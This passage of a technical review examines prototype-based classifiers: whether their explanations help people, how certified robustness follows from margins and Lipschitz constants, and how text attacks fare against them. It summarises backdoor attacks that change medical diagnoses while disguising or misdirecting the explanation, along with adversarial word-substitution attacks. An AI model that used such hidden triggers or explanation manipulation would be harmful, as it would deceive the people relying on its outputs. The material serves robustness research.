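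For an ordinary prototype network, an easier option is to show some examples from the edge of the group alongside those nearest the centre. If a clustering loss has worked as intended, the edge examples should still clearly belong with the others.

### When the nearest prototype does not decide

A match can be close and convincing but have little influence on the prediction, because the final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight. A prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 5 adds 4.5 to its class's score, while a prototype from another class with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 14 adds 7. An explanation that shows only the nearest prototype would then point to the wrong class.

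Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, found this problem in PIPNet, an image classifier with non-negative final-layer weights. PIPNet classified a fish crow as a common raven. The most similar prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly indicated the crow, but a less similar prototype, a hooked beak, had a larger weight. Weights also differed widely between classes, averaging 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. Tightening the clusters doesn't fix this problem. Explanations should rank prototypes by their contribution, which is similarity times weight, and show both the similarity and the weight.

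The paper also identifies contradictory explanations in an earlier design, Classification-by-Components, where the presence or absence of a prototype can count as evidence for a class, or the network can ignore the prototype. The class probability is the weight of the evidence that agrees with the input, divided by the total weight of the evidence used. For example, a class might have one relevant prototype, which the network detects with certainty. If the network requires that prototype with probability 0.9, the class probability is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If it requires it with probability 0.001, the class probability is 0.001/0.001, which is also 1. The prediction is therefore completely confident even when, according to the explanation, the network ignores its only evidence 99.9% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues remove the contradiction by giving each class a set of prototype weights that must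 add up to 1.

The revised network reached 87.8% accuracy on bird species, compared with 84.3% for PIPNet. Its accuracy fell to 28.6% when it could use only evidence from features that were present. PIPNet doesn't use evidence from absent features, so not every network needs it. But for a network that does use it, a list of the nearest prototypes leaves out much of what determines its predictions.

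Saralajew and colleagues conclude that deep prototype networks are at best partially interpretable. The final step can be clear, but the encoder that determines which inputs lie close together remains opaque. A clustering loss changes the distances the encoder produces without explaining them.

### Whether the explanations help people

Das and colleagues tested whether examples from their detector, PROTOTEX, helped non-experts recognise propaganda. They chose 20 test sentences, five each of correctly detected propaganda, missed propaganda, correctly identified non-propaganda and false alarms. For each sentence, they took the five prototypes that most influenced the prediction and represented each by its nearest training example. Participants received definitions of four types of propaganda and a warning that the model was wrong half the time. They rated each sentence on a scale from "definitely"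 to "definitely not" propaganda, or could say they had no idea. They gave 540 responses in total.

Without any help, participants were right 59% of the time. Presenting five random training sentences as an explanation lowered this to 44%. The effect of the real explanations depended on whether the model was right. Das and colleagues simulated models of different accuracy by selecting responses afterwards.

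| Accuracy of the simulated model | Participants' accuracy with prediction and examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 84% |

On a straight line between the first and last rows, people with the model's help would match their unaided accuracy of 59% when the model is about 57% accurate. If the model were less accurate than that, they would do better on their own. Examples shown without the prediction also misled people when the model was always wrong, cutting their accuracy to 38%.

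The gain at the top of the table is not all due to the examples. The study never showed people the prediction alone, and anyone who copied a model that was always right would have scored 100%. The 100% row also covers only sentences that the model classified correctly, while the unaided figure appears to cover all 20. If those sentences were also easier for people, they account for part of the gain.

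In a second task, participants guessed the model's prediction from the examples. They were right 50% of the time with PROTOTEX examples and 43.3% with random ones. However, 23.3% of responses to the random examples were "no idea", compared with 8% for the PROTOTEX examples. Among the responses that gave a guess, accuracy was about 54% with PROTOTEX examples and 56% with random ones. The PROTOTEX examples seem to have made people more willing to guess, but their guesses were no more accurate.

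The study by Das and colleagues gives some support for showing prototype examples when the model is accurate. It did not compare clustering weights, so it does not show how tight the clusters should be.

### Attacks on what the explanation shows

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced each prototype in a bird classifier with the closest patch in embedding space from photographs of cars, then trained the network for ten more epochs. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best encoder and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one explanation, a bird's eye matched a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

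The network can probably tolerate this because it uses prototypes as reference points. The distances to d + 1 well-placed points are enough to fix a position in d-dimensional space, whatever the points depict, and one of these classifiers had 2,000 prototypes. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the prototypes are meaningful to people.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIPNet classifiers of skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that changes the prediction when a trigger appears, here a small patch in a corner of the image. In the "disguising" version, an extra training term pulled the embedding of the altered image towards that of the original, so the explanation stayed nearly the same while the diagnosis changed. In the "red herring" version, the explanation also changed and drew attention away from the trigger. The attacks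 changed about 85% of predictions on images with a trigger and lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Clustering may carry a similar risk, since the disguising attack uses closeness in embedding space to hide the reason for a prediction.

These attackers had access to the model or its training, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues changed only the input, though they needed to know the model's weights. Both kinds of attack are a risk for someone who downloads a trained classifier. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a prototype model on images of ballots, with attackers who could not see the model's parameters, and found it as vulnerable as ordinary models when judged by accuracy. Some researchers have suggested that prototype networks might resist ordinary attacks because the attacker would have to manipulate the explanation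 as well, but an attacker who only wants to change the recorded vote doesn't need a convincing explanation.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how explanation quality changes with the clustering weight, so the direct effect of tighter clusters on explanations is still unknown. The car experiment by Oscar Li and colleagues comes closest, but they compared only two settings, with and without the clustering loss, and judged the pictures by eye. Maximilian Li and colleagues also judged explanations by eye, and they kept the clustering weight at 0.8. With convolutional encoders, they saw no difference in explanation quality between kinds of prototype, despite large differences in accuracy.

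*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) reports a related experiment on text. Its classifier compares short spans of a review with prototypes, which it regularly moves towards typical training sentences. Removing that step lowered accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 88.6%. Wei and Zhu take this as evidence that the step also matters for interpretability, but they measured only accuracy in that comparison, and the step moves prototypes, not samples. Using prototypes from Yelp reviews to classify hotel reviews lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They interpret this as evidence that the prototypes capture general patterns, but the car-patch experiment shows that a classifier can remain accurate even when its prototypes come from an unrelated subject.

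Accuracy can also improve without a clustering term. The revised network of Saralajew and colleagues outperformed PIPNet without a term that pulls prototypes and samples together. They note that interpreting its prototypes takes expert knowledge and that the field lacks quantitative ways to assess such interpretations.

### Checks to run

Each check should cover the λc = 0 baseline as well as the chosen network.

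**Purity of the nearest examples.** One check is to count how many of the ten examples nearest each prototype share a label. Class labels are too coarse for this, because a collapsed class scores 100%. Finer labels, like those used to check for subclasses, show whether the prototype represents anything more specific than the class. If reviews about acting and reviews about jokes are equally common, ten random reviews will include at least eight of one kind about 11% of the time, so about two of 20 meaningless prototypes would look fairly pure by chance. A person can also try to name the common theme of each set of examples, without knowing which sets come from prototypes and which are random members of the same class.

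**Stability under small changes.** One test is to replace a word with a synonym or recompress an image, keep the cases where the prediction stays the same, and count how many of the five examples shown also stay the same. Comparing examples is better than comparing prototype numbers, because a switch between two duplicate prototypes makes no difference to the reader. Random harmless changes will miss the worst cases, so a deliberate search like that of Hoffmann and colleagues should follow. Sourati and colleagues show shifts in the prototypes behind predictions on attacked texts.

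Counting the distinct examples across all prototypes, as Das and colleagues did, reveals duplicates. A network with many duplicates can pass the stability check simply because its prototypes show so few distinct examples.

One test is to have people classify inputs under four conditions: with no help, with the model's prediction alone, with the prediction and prototype examples, and with the prediction and random examples from the predicted class. If random examples help as much as prototypes, the prototypes convey only the label. The model should be wrong about as often as it would be in practice, so that the study also detects misplaced trust. Small studies can easily miss a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct, each condition needs about 350 independent responses, and more if each participant answers several questions.

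## When tight clusters protect against small input changes

Tighter clusters protect a prediction only if an attacker must make a larger change to the input to alter it. The size of the change needed depends on how far the embedding lies from the decision boundary and how much the network amplifies small differences between inputs.

### The margin in embedding space

Suppose a network assigns each input to the class of its nearest prototype. Let d⁺ be the distance from a correctly classified embedding to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker moves the embedding by δ, the triangle inequality says that its distance to any prototype changes by at most δ. The most the attacker can achieve is to raise d⁺ by δ and lower d⁻ by δ. The prediction can change only if d⁺ + δ ≥ d⁻ − δ, so δ has to be at least

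ε = ½(d⁻ − d⁺).

This is the margin defined earlier, and no smaller move in any direction changes the decision. (In this section, ε stands for the margin, not the attacker's limit.) *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves this for every distance that comes from a norm, and for some more general ones. It also shows that the bound is tight, meaning that for some points a move of exactly ε reaches the boundary. For example, if an embedding lies on the line between two prototypes, 2 units from the right one and 8 from the wrong one, ε is 3, and a move of 3 units towards the wrong prototype takes the embedding to the midpoint.

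Away from that line, the margin understates the distance to the boundary. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use a sharper formula. For two prototypes a distance D apart, the Euclidean distance from the embedding to the boundary between them is

(d⁻² − d⁺²)/(2D) = ε × (d⁻ + d⁺)/D.

The factor (d⁻ + d⁺)/D is never below 1. With the right prototype at (0, 0), the wrong one at (10, 0) and the embedding at (2, 6), d⁺ is 6.3, d⁻ is 10 and ε is only 1.8, although the boundary is 3 units away. If a clustering loss moves the embedding to (2, 0), ε rises to 3 but the boundary is no further away. Removing sideways spread therefore increases ε without making the prediction any safer. Because ε cannot exceed D/2, only more separation between the prototypes can increase it once the spread is close to zero.

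Many prototype networks, including those of Sourati and colleagues, combine the distances in a learned final layer. If an embedding moves by δ, one class's lead over another changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. The safe distance is the smallest value of the lead divided by that sum across all rival classes. With two prototypes and weights of −1 and 0 for one class and 0 and −1 for the other, the sum is 2 and the formula gives the margin again. Cosine distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. However, a nearest-prototype network that uses it can scale all vectors to length 1 and compute the margin from Euclidean distances, which then rank the prototypes in the same order.

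### From embeddings to inputs

A network f has Lipschitz constant L around an input x if, for every other input x′ in the region of interest,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

Khan and colleagues combine this with the margin in a composition theorem: if the margin at x is ε and the network stretches distances from x by at most L, the prediction is the same for every input within ε/L of x. The proof takes three lines:

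1. Take any input x′ closer to x than ε/L.
2. Its embedding is closer to f(x) than L × ε/L = ε.
3. No move smaller than ε changes the decision, so x′ gets the same class as x.

*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026), an earlier conference paper, contains the same theorem and proof. Both papers call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it shows that a larger margin alone is not enough for robustness. The table applies the theorem to the example with prototypes 10 units apart.

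| Change to the network | d⁺ | d⁻ | Margin ε | L | Safe radius ε/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Tighter clusters, same L | 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Tighter clusters, L doubled | 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.225 |
| All embedding distances halved | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 |

Tightening raises the margin by half, so it increases the guaranteed radius only if L stays below 15. At L = 20, the guaranteed radius is smaller than before, even though every measure of spread has improved. In the last row, all embeddings and prototypes shrink by the same factor, as discussed earlier. This multiplies both ε and L by that factor, so their ratio stays the same.

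### The limit set by the inputs

The distance between inputs of different classes also limits the safe radius. Take two correctly classified inputs of different classes that lie 2r apart, and suppose the network's prediction stays the same within radius ρ₁ of the first and ρ₂ of the second. If ρ₁ + ρ₂ were more than 2r, the two regions would overlap, and an input in the overlap would need both labels. The average of the two radii therefore cannot exceed r. This bound depends only on the distance between the inputs, so it holds however tight the clusters are in embedding space.

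In the example, suppose the two inputs are 0.6 apart, so r is 0.3. If each embedding lies 2 units from its own prototype on the line between the prototypes, the embeddings are 6 units apart, and L must be at least 6/0.6 = 10. If training moves each embedding to 0.5 units from its prototype, the embeddings are 9 units apart, and L must be at least 9/0.6 = 15. The best possible radius is 0.3 in both cases, since 3/10 and 4.5/15 are equal.

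Tightening can still help when some inputs are better protected than others. If the two margins are 1 and 5 and L is 10, the radii are 0.1 and 0.5. If the first embedding moves towards its prototype and the second moves slightly away from its own, both radii could become 0.3. The average stays the same, but the weaker input is better protected. Tightening can also help if training makes the encoder less steep, but a clustering loss does nothing to ensure that.

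Even perfectly tight clusters can leave inputs poorly protected. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0 and below and class B at 0.6 and above. One encoder maps all of class A to a prototype at 0 and all of class B to a prototype at 10, and rises at a constant rate across the gap. Its Lipschitz constant L is 10/0.6 ≈ 16.7, so the safe radius is 5/16.7 ≈ 0.3. A second encoder uses the same prototypes but rises from 0 to 10 between inputs 0 and 0.1. Its L is 100, and an input at 0 changes class after a move of only 0.05. Both encoders have zero spread and the same separation on the data, so no measure computed from the embeddings of the data can distinguish them.

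*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) shows that if all classes are at least 2r apart, the first kind of solution always exists in principle, meaning some classifier is both fully accurate and robust up to radius r. Training may not find this classifier, however. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in which many straight boundaries separate two classes perfectly but only one achieves the largest possible radius. To find that one, training needs samples near the edges of the classes. A clustering loss has no term that places the boundary midway between those edges.

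### Khan and colleagues' experiment

To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add a Lipschitz loss to cross-entropy. For each training image xᵢ, they create a neighbour yᵢ by adding random noise, and they penalise the network if it stretches the distance between the two by more than L:

Σᵢ max(0, ‖f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)‖² − L²‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²).

They trained one encoder with this loss and one without it on each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images from ten easy ImageNet classes. They set L to 0.032 and the weight of the loss to 10. On each encoder they compared three final layers. They trained a linear layer together with the encoder, and froze the encoder before fitting the other two, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and generalized learning vector quantization with one prototype per class. Each prototype was an image,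 which the encoder turned into an embedding.

None of the six combinations used a clustering loss, so the experiment tests the effects of L and the final layer, not of cluster tightness. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent without and with the Lipschitz loss, averaged over five data splits.

| Final layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.24 → 98.36 | 78.97 → 76.31 | 73.20 → 65.19 |
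| SVM | 98.34 → 98.46 | 78.79 → 76.82 | 78.14 → 68.35 |
| Prototypes | 97.82 → 98.09 | 79.18 → 76.49 | 76.40 → 67.19 |

For the linear layer, the Lipschitz loss lowered accuracy by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.01 on Imagenette, but did not lower it on the digits. Khan and colleagues attribute the large drop on Imagenette to slower training, since every network had the same 50 passes over the data.

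The clearest gain in robustness was on the digits. When projected gradient descent could change every pixel by up to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, prototypes with the Lipschitz loss kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three networks without the loss fell to almost zero. Under the weaker fast gradient sign method, prototypes with the loss kept about 81% accuracy at the same limit and 43% at 0.40. For prototypes, the loss raised the average Euclidean change needed by the Carlini–Wagner attack from 1.57 to 2.93. For each of the other two final layers, the loss raised it from 0.91 to 1.79.

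Results on photographs were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of 0.194 to fool the prototype network with or without the Lipschitz loss. On Imagenette, adding the loss raised the required change from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation. The figure for the ordinary linear network moved from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs on Imagenette, so a difference of 0.03 means little. Under projected gradient descent, prototypes with the Lipschitz loss were the most robust combination on CIFAR-10, but on Imagenette the SVM with the loss did better over most of the useful range. In its results section, the paper reports that the linear and SVM layers clearly gained robustness to small attacks on photographs, but it contradicts this in its discussion, which says the gain was confined to the digits.

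Even without the Lipschitz loss, prototypes resisted the fast gradient sign method better than the linear and SVM final layers on all three datasets. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the prototypes' built-in margin. But one prototype per class gives the same kind of boundary as the other two layers, so any real advantage must come from where training puts that boundary. The gradient attacks may also explain part of the difference, because they maximised cross-entropy for the linear and SVM layers but a different loss for the prototypes.

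Measured robustness can depend heavily on the loss that the attack maximises. In preliminary experiments with L = 1, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz loss in the attack's objective, which made the network look much more robust than it was. Khalid and Paaßen also used L = 1 and reported that prototypes with Lipschitz training were consistently the most robust combination on all three datasets. Khan and colleagues later found that the Lipschitz loss does almost nothing when L is above about 0.7, so the same mistake may explain Khalid and Paaßen's earlier gains.

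### Why the radius is not guaranteed

The Lipschitz loss discourages stretching but does not prevent it. At the chosen settings, the network exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs of digits and 95% of the pairs from CIFAR-10. A heavier weight on the loss enforces the limit better but can greatly reduce accuracy. Each cell below gives the results at weights of 1, 10 and 100.

| Dataset | Pairs over the limit (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
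|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 / 25 / 4 | 98.5 / 98.3 / 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 95 / 40 | 78.1 / 75.5 / 67.0 |
| Imagenette | 98 / 55 / 13 | 76.4 / 66.5 / 30.7 |

The violation rates understate the problem, because random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. On the digits, the average stretch of the sampled pairs was 0.028, below the limit of 0.032. But each image has 784 pixels and its embedding has only 16 numbers, so if the encoder is roughly linear over the sampled distance, at most 16 independent directions affect the embedding and most of the noise has no effect. For the average to reach 0.028, the encoder's stretch in its steepest direction must be at least 0.028 × √(784/16), or about 0.2. This is six times the limit, so dividing the margin by 0.032 would overstate the safe radius at least sixfold. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 0.56, or 18 times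 the limit. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their robustness results as empirical, not certified.

Setting a smaller L doesn't solve this. The embeddings move closer together as the network stretches less, so ε falls along with L. In the experiments, the Lipschitz loss changed in almost the same way during training with L = 0.032 as with L = 0.

A researcher can still check a clustering loss by searching near held-out inputs, as an attacker would, for the change that stretches the embedding most, then dividing the margin by the largest stretch found. The true L is at least as large as this stretch, so the ratio is an upper limit on the radius that the theorem can guarantee. If a higher clustering weight λc raises the margin but lowers the ratio, the larger margin is not evidence of better protection.

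### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A guarantee requires an upper bound on L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to get one from the layers. A linear layer can stretch a distance by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the product of these limits over all layers is an upper bound for the whole network. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually far too high. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no input meets the worst case in every layer. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that cannot stretch distances at all, for example by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, so that L is at most 1.

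Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, scored the top class 10.2 above the runner-up, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to eliminate that lead. A network with L = 1 was guaranteed to keep its prediction for the same photograph under any change of length up to 0.24.

When the Lipschitz constant L is held at 1, every unit of extra margin adds a unit of guaranteed radius, so the theoretical case for tightening clusters is strongest here. The network still has to learn large margins, and Brau and colleagues note that a network trained without regard to margins can give guarantees close to zero. A clustering loss alone could shrink the margins by pulling the classes closer to each other.

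Text classifiers built on BERT use attention layers, which multiply functions of the input by one another. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no attention-based network with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks. For other text classifiers, they describe a method that guarantees the prediction will stay the same up to a certain number of edits.

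Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the theorem with deliberately shaped clusters, in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They fine-tuned a pretrained image encoder so that its embeddings formed roughly Gaussian clusters, then classified each input by the best-fitting cluster. To get the radius, they divided a safe distance in embedding space by the local L, so an estimate of L that is too low would make the radius look too large. On CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy for changes of length up to 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which it also guarantees the stated radius.

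However, Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimated L with a sampling method called CLEVER, which can underestimate it, so the 78.2% is not a strict guarantee. They also used an encoder that had already been adversarially trained, and their comparison with other methods doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the cluster shape. Their theory does allow for clusters that are only approximately Gaussian. The certified accuracy falls by at most √(k/2), where k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the real distribution of embeddings is from the fitted one. A divergence of 0.02 lowers the certified accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the possible drop is 100 points, so the theory guarantees no accuracy.

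### Prototypes in input space

Without an encoder, distances between inputs are unchanged, so L is 1 and the margin is itself a guaranteed radius. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues used this to certify classifiers that compare raw pixels with prototypes. Computing the guarantee takes one extra arithmetic operation per prediction. On the digits, a network with 256 prototypes per class reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 34.4% certified accuracy for input changes of length up to 1.58.

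The certified figure was low mostly because the margin was a loose bound. Voráček and Hein computed the exact distance to the boundary for a model of the same kind and found that 67.1% of the digits were safe at that radius. They then trained prototypes to maximise the tighter bound directly, which raised clean accuracy to 97.3% and certified accuracy to 73.0%. The best neural network with a non-probabilistic guarantee in their comparison reached 62.8% certified accuracy.

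Prototypes don't make a classifier robust if training ignores the margin. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a prototype model with softmax and cross-entropy. It misclassified 1.7% of clean digits, compared with 3.7% for the model trained to increase the margin. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the softmax model's error rose to 100%, while the margin-trained model's rose to 16%.

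The main weakness of pixel prototypes is low accuracy on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the version with 128 prototypes per class classified only 48.6% of clean images correctly. The 2025 network of Saralajew and colleagues has the same trade-off between accuracy and proven robustness, since its guarantee applies to the version without a deep encoder.

Voráček and Hein tried to avoid the trade-off with LPIPS, a perceptual metric that compares two images by the features a fixed neural network extracts from them. They placed the prototypes in that feature space and measured the attacker's changes with the same metric. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 80.3% and certified accuracy was 40.5%. An adversarially trained network from an earlier study had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under a specific attack, which is not a guarantee against other attacks.

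But the guarantee doesn't cover changes measured in pixels, because the network behind the metric can turn a small pixel change into a large change in measured distance. When an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, the accuracy of Voráček and Hein's model fell to 49%, and at 8/255 it was 0%. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed in *LipSim* that attackers can fool perceptual metrics themselves. They built a metric on a network with L = 1, which limits how much a small change in the pixels can alter the measured similarity.

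## Testing robustness in text classifiers

Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the guarantees in the previous section do not cover text classifiers built on models such as BERT. Researchers have to test these classifiers by attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed. Sourati and colleagues (2024) did this for prototype networks trained with several clustering weights and found that a high clustering weight makes a text classifier easier to attack.

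### Models and data

They built prototype networks on three pretrained encoders: BERT, ELECTRA and the encoder half of BART. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on each encoder, with a standard final layer instead of prototypes. Training did not converge when they updated the whole encoder of a prototype network, so they froze all but the last encoder layer in both kinds of model. The prototypes started at random positions and had no assigned class.

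The texts came from three datasets. IMDB contains film reviews in two classes, averaging 234 tokens (words or pieces of words). AG News has news articles in four classes, and DBPedia has short encyclopedia entries in nine. A further test used 148 altered film-review sentences from AdvGLUE, a public collection of adversarial texts. These sentences are based on the SST-2 dataset.

The prototype networks had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 64 prototypes and used either Euclidean or cosine distance. The clustering, reverse and separation terms each had a weight of 0, 0.9 or 10. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations for each encoder and dataset. The weight of 0.9 had worked well in earlier research and in the study's own trials, and 10 was chosen to let one term dominate training.

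Each of their prototypes seems to hold a separate 768-number vector for each of 512 token positions, because adding four prototypes adds 1,572,864 parameters, or 393,216 (512 × 768) per prototype. If so, when an attack inserts a token near the start of a text, every later token shifts and the network compares it with a different part of the prototype. A misspelling can have the same effect by splitting one word into several tokens.

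### The attacks

All five attacks look for the words that most affect the prediction and alter them until the label changes. DeepWordBug alters characters. TextBugger inserts spaces, deletes or swaps letters, and substitutes similar characters or words. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, and BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context. These attacks can work from the model's outputs alone. TextBugger also has a white-box form that uses gradients, but Sourati and colleagues report no white-box results.

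In one example, TextFooler replaced one occurrence of "saint" with "street" in a DBPedia entry about Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century Welsh saint. The network's prediction changed from "agent", the class that includes people, to "place", and the two prototypes that mattered most to the prediction changed from agent prototypes to place prototypes. These prototypes correctly showed what had gone wrong inside the network, but the altered entry now describes a street, so the error is partly due to the attack changing the entry's meaning.

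To check whether the attacks preserved meaning, Sourati and colleagues compared the original and altered texts with an OpenAI embedding model and found an average similarity of 0.97. This is weak evidence of preserved meaning when an attack replaces a single word, since that may barely move the embedding of a whole text.

They used both aimed and collected attacks. In an aimed attack, the attacker searches for changes that fool the model under test. They ran these until they had about 800 successes per attack method where possible, then reported the attack success rate and the share of words changed. For the collected attacks, they attacked classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT and kept the altered versions of texts on which all three could be fooled. For example, BAE fooled all three on 347 DBPedia entries, which gave 1,041 altered texts, one per classifier for each entry. They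 then measured the accuracy of the prototype networks and ordinary models on these collections.

### Aimed attacks

Sourati and colleagues compared prototype networks with ordinary models under aimed attacks, using three encoders, three datasets and five attack methods, for a total of 45 comparisons. When they chose the prototype settings that gave the lowest attack success rate, the prototype network was more robust in all 45. Averaged over all settings, prototype networks had the lower attack success rate in 44 and tied in the other.

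The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the settings are chosen. When TextFooler attacked BART on IMDB, the results were:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 100.0% |
| Prototype network, average over settings | 88.5% |
| Prototype network, best settings | 73.1% |

Choosing the best settings raises the apparent gain from 11.5 to 26.9 percentage points. Even with those settings, the attack succeeds on almost three-quarters of the reviews that the network initially classifies correctly. If this network has the 97.3% clean accuracy reported for BART prototypes on IMDB, its robust accuracy is about 26%.

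TextFooler also had to change more words to fool the prototype network: 13.6% at the best settings and 10.1% on average, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary model. However, across the 45 comparisons, the attacker had to change more words for the prototype network in 71% of cases at the best settings and only 31% on average.

The share of words changed is hard to interpret by itself. If an attack fails on the texts that would have needed the most changes, the average excludes those texts, so the attack can appear to need fewer changes against a more robust model.

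### Collected attacks

The collected attacks provide 48 comparisons, including one for each encoder on the AdvGLUE sentences. Prototype networks were more accurate than ordinary models in 93.7% of these comparisons at their best settings, but in only 31.2% when averaged over settings.

The table gives the published accuracies, in per cent, averaged over encoders and attack methods. The last column is for ordinary models with extra training on altered texts (adversarial augmentation).

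| Dataset | Ordinary | Prototypes, average settings | Prototypes, best settings | Ordinary with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 69.7 | 68.4 | 76.1 | 73.0 |
| DBPedia | 71.9 | 69.6 | 75.5 | 84.9 |
| IMDB | 85.5 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| SST-2 (AdvGLUE) | 38.7 | 47.0 | 55.7 | not tested |

Over all 48 comparisons, the best settings were 4.7 points more accurate than the ordinary models, and the average settings were 2.8 points less accurate. Part of that 7.5-point difference is probably luck, because Sourati and colleagues chose the best settings by the same robustness measure that they then reported, and did no comparable search for the ordinary models. If 270 networks were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation of 2.7 points could therefore produce the whole difference.

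A fairer comparison would choose the settings on one set of attacked texts and report results on another. It would also tune the ordinary models in a similar way, for example by searching over learning rates. Until someone does this, the results at the best settings show what prototype networks might achieve, and the averages are closer to what picking settings at random would give.

Prototype networks resisted aimed attacks better in nearly every comparison but did worse on most of the collected texts, and the averages show the same split. One possible reason is that ordinary mistakes lower accuracy on collected texts but do not affect the attack success rate, so poor clean accuracy at some settings would lower only the collected-text results.

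Another possibility is that prototype networks hinder the attacker's search. The attacks rank words by how much each one affects the model's output, so the ranking is less useful if the output barely changes until the label flips. An attack could then fail even though a successful alteration exists, and altered texts found by attacking another model could still work. A white-box attack, or a black-box attack with a much larger search, would help test this.

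Adversarial augmentation beat the best prototype settings in 71.2% of comparisons, including all 15 on DBPedia. Prototypes did better in the other 13. Five of these were with ELECTRA on AG News, where augmentation sometimes made the ordinary model worse, and the rest were spread across AG News and IMDB. Augmentation trained models on the kinds of change used in the test, so it might help less against a new attack. Prototype networks need no altered texts, and training one with 16 prototypes takes at most about 5% longer than training an ordinary model. The two methods could be combined, but Sourati and colleagues tested augmentation only on ordinary models.

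They also found that in every condition at least one prototype network beat GPT-4o and Llama 3, two large language models from 2024 that they used without fine-tuning. Much of this difference is unrelated to attacks, since GPT-4o classified only 71.4% of unaltered AG News articles correctly. It scored between 57.1% and 79.9% on the altered ones.

### The effect of the clustering weight

To study a setting, Sourati and colleagues fixed it at each value in turn, chose the best values for the others, and averaged the results over encoders and attack methods. Aimed attacks succeeded more often at high values of λc. The other two measures, the share of words changed and accuracy on collected texts, showed the same trend. Sourati and colleagues found no clear effect of the encoder, the distance function, or the weights of the reverse and separation terms.

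Selecting settings is less of a problem here than in the comparison with ordinary models. Each value of λc can be combined with the same 90 combinations of the other settings, so each has the same number of chances to do well by luck. The measures also agree, so the trend is unlikely to come only from poor clean accuracy, which would lower accuracy on collected texts but would not by itself raise the success rate of attacks on correctly classified texts.

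However, the other settings were chosen afresh at each weight, so more than λc may change between the results. The best network at 0.9 might use Euclidean distance and the best at 10 cosine distance, for which the same weight usually pulls much less, and the best number of prototypes might differ too. With only three weights, the experiment also cannot show where between 0.9 and 10 the harm begins.

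### The effect of the number of prototypes

Robustness was poor with two prototypes and roughly stable from four to 64. Sourati and colleagues suggest that two prototypes capture too few patterns in the data to distinguish the classes. The abstract of their published paper gives the effect of the number of prototypes as much prominence as the effect of clustering.

The design of the final layer makes this explanation more precise. The layer multiplies each distance by a weight and adds the results, with no constant term. With two prototypes, the score of class c is

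score(c) = w₁(c)·d₁ + w₂(c)·d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the prototypes. Doubling both distances doubles every score and leaves the highest score in the same class. The prediction therefore depends only on the ratio d₁/d₂.

Each of the nine classes can occupy only one interval of that ratio, so the network has to arrange them in a row. A small change in the ratio can then move a text from a class in the middle into the class on either side. Four prototypes provide three independent ratios, which leave much more room to separate the classes. This argument does not apply to IMDB, which has two classes and needs only one dividing point.

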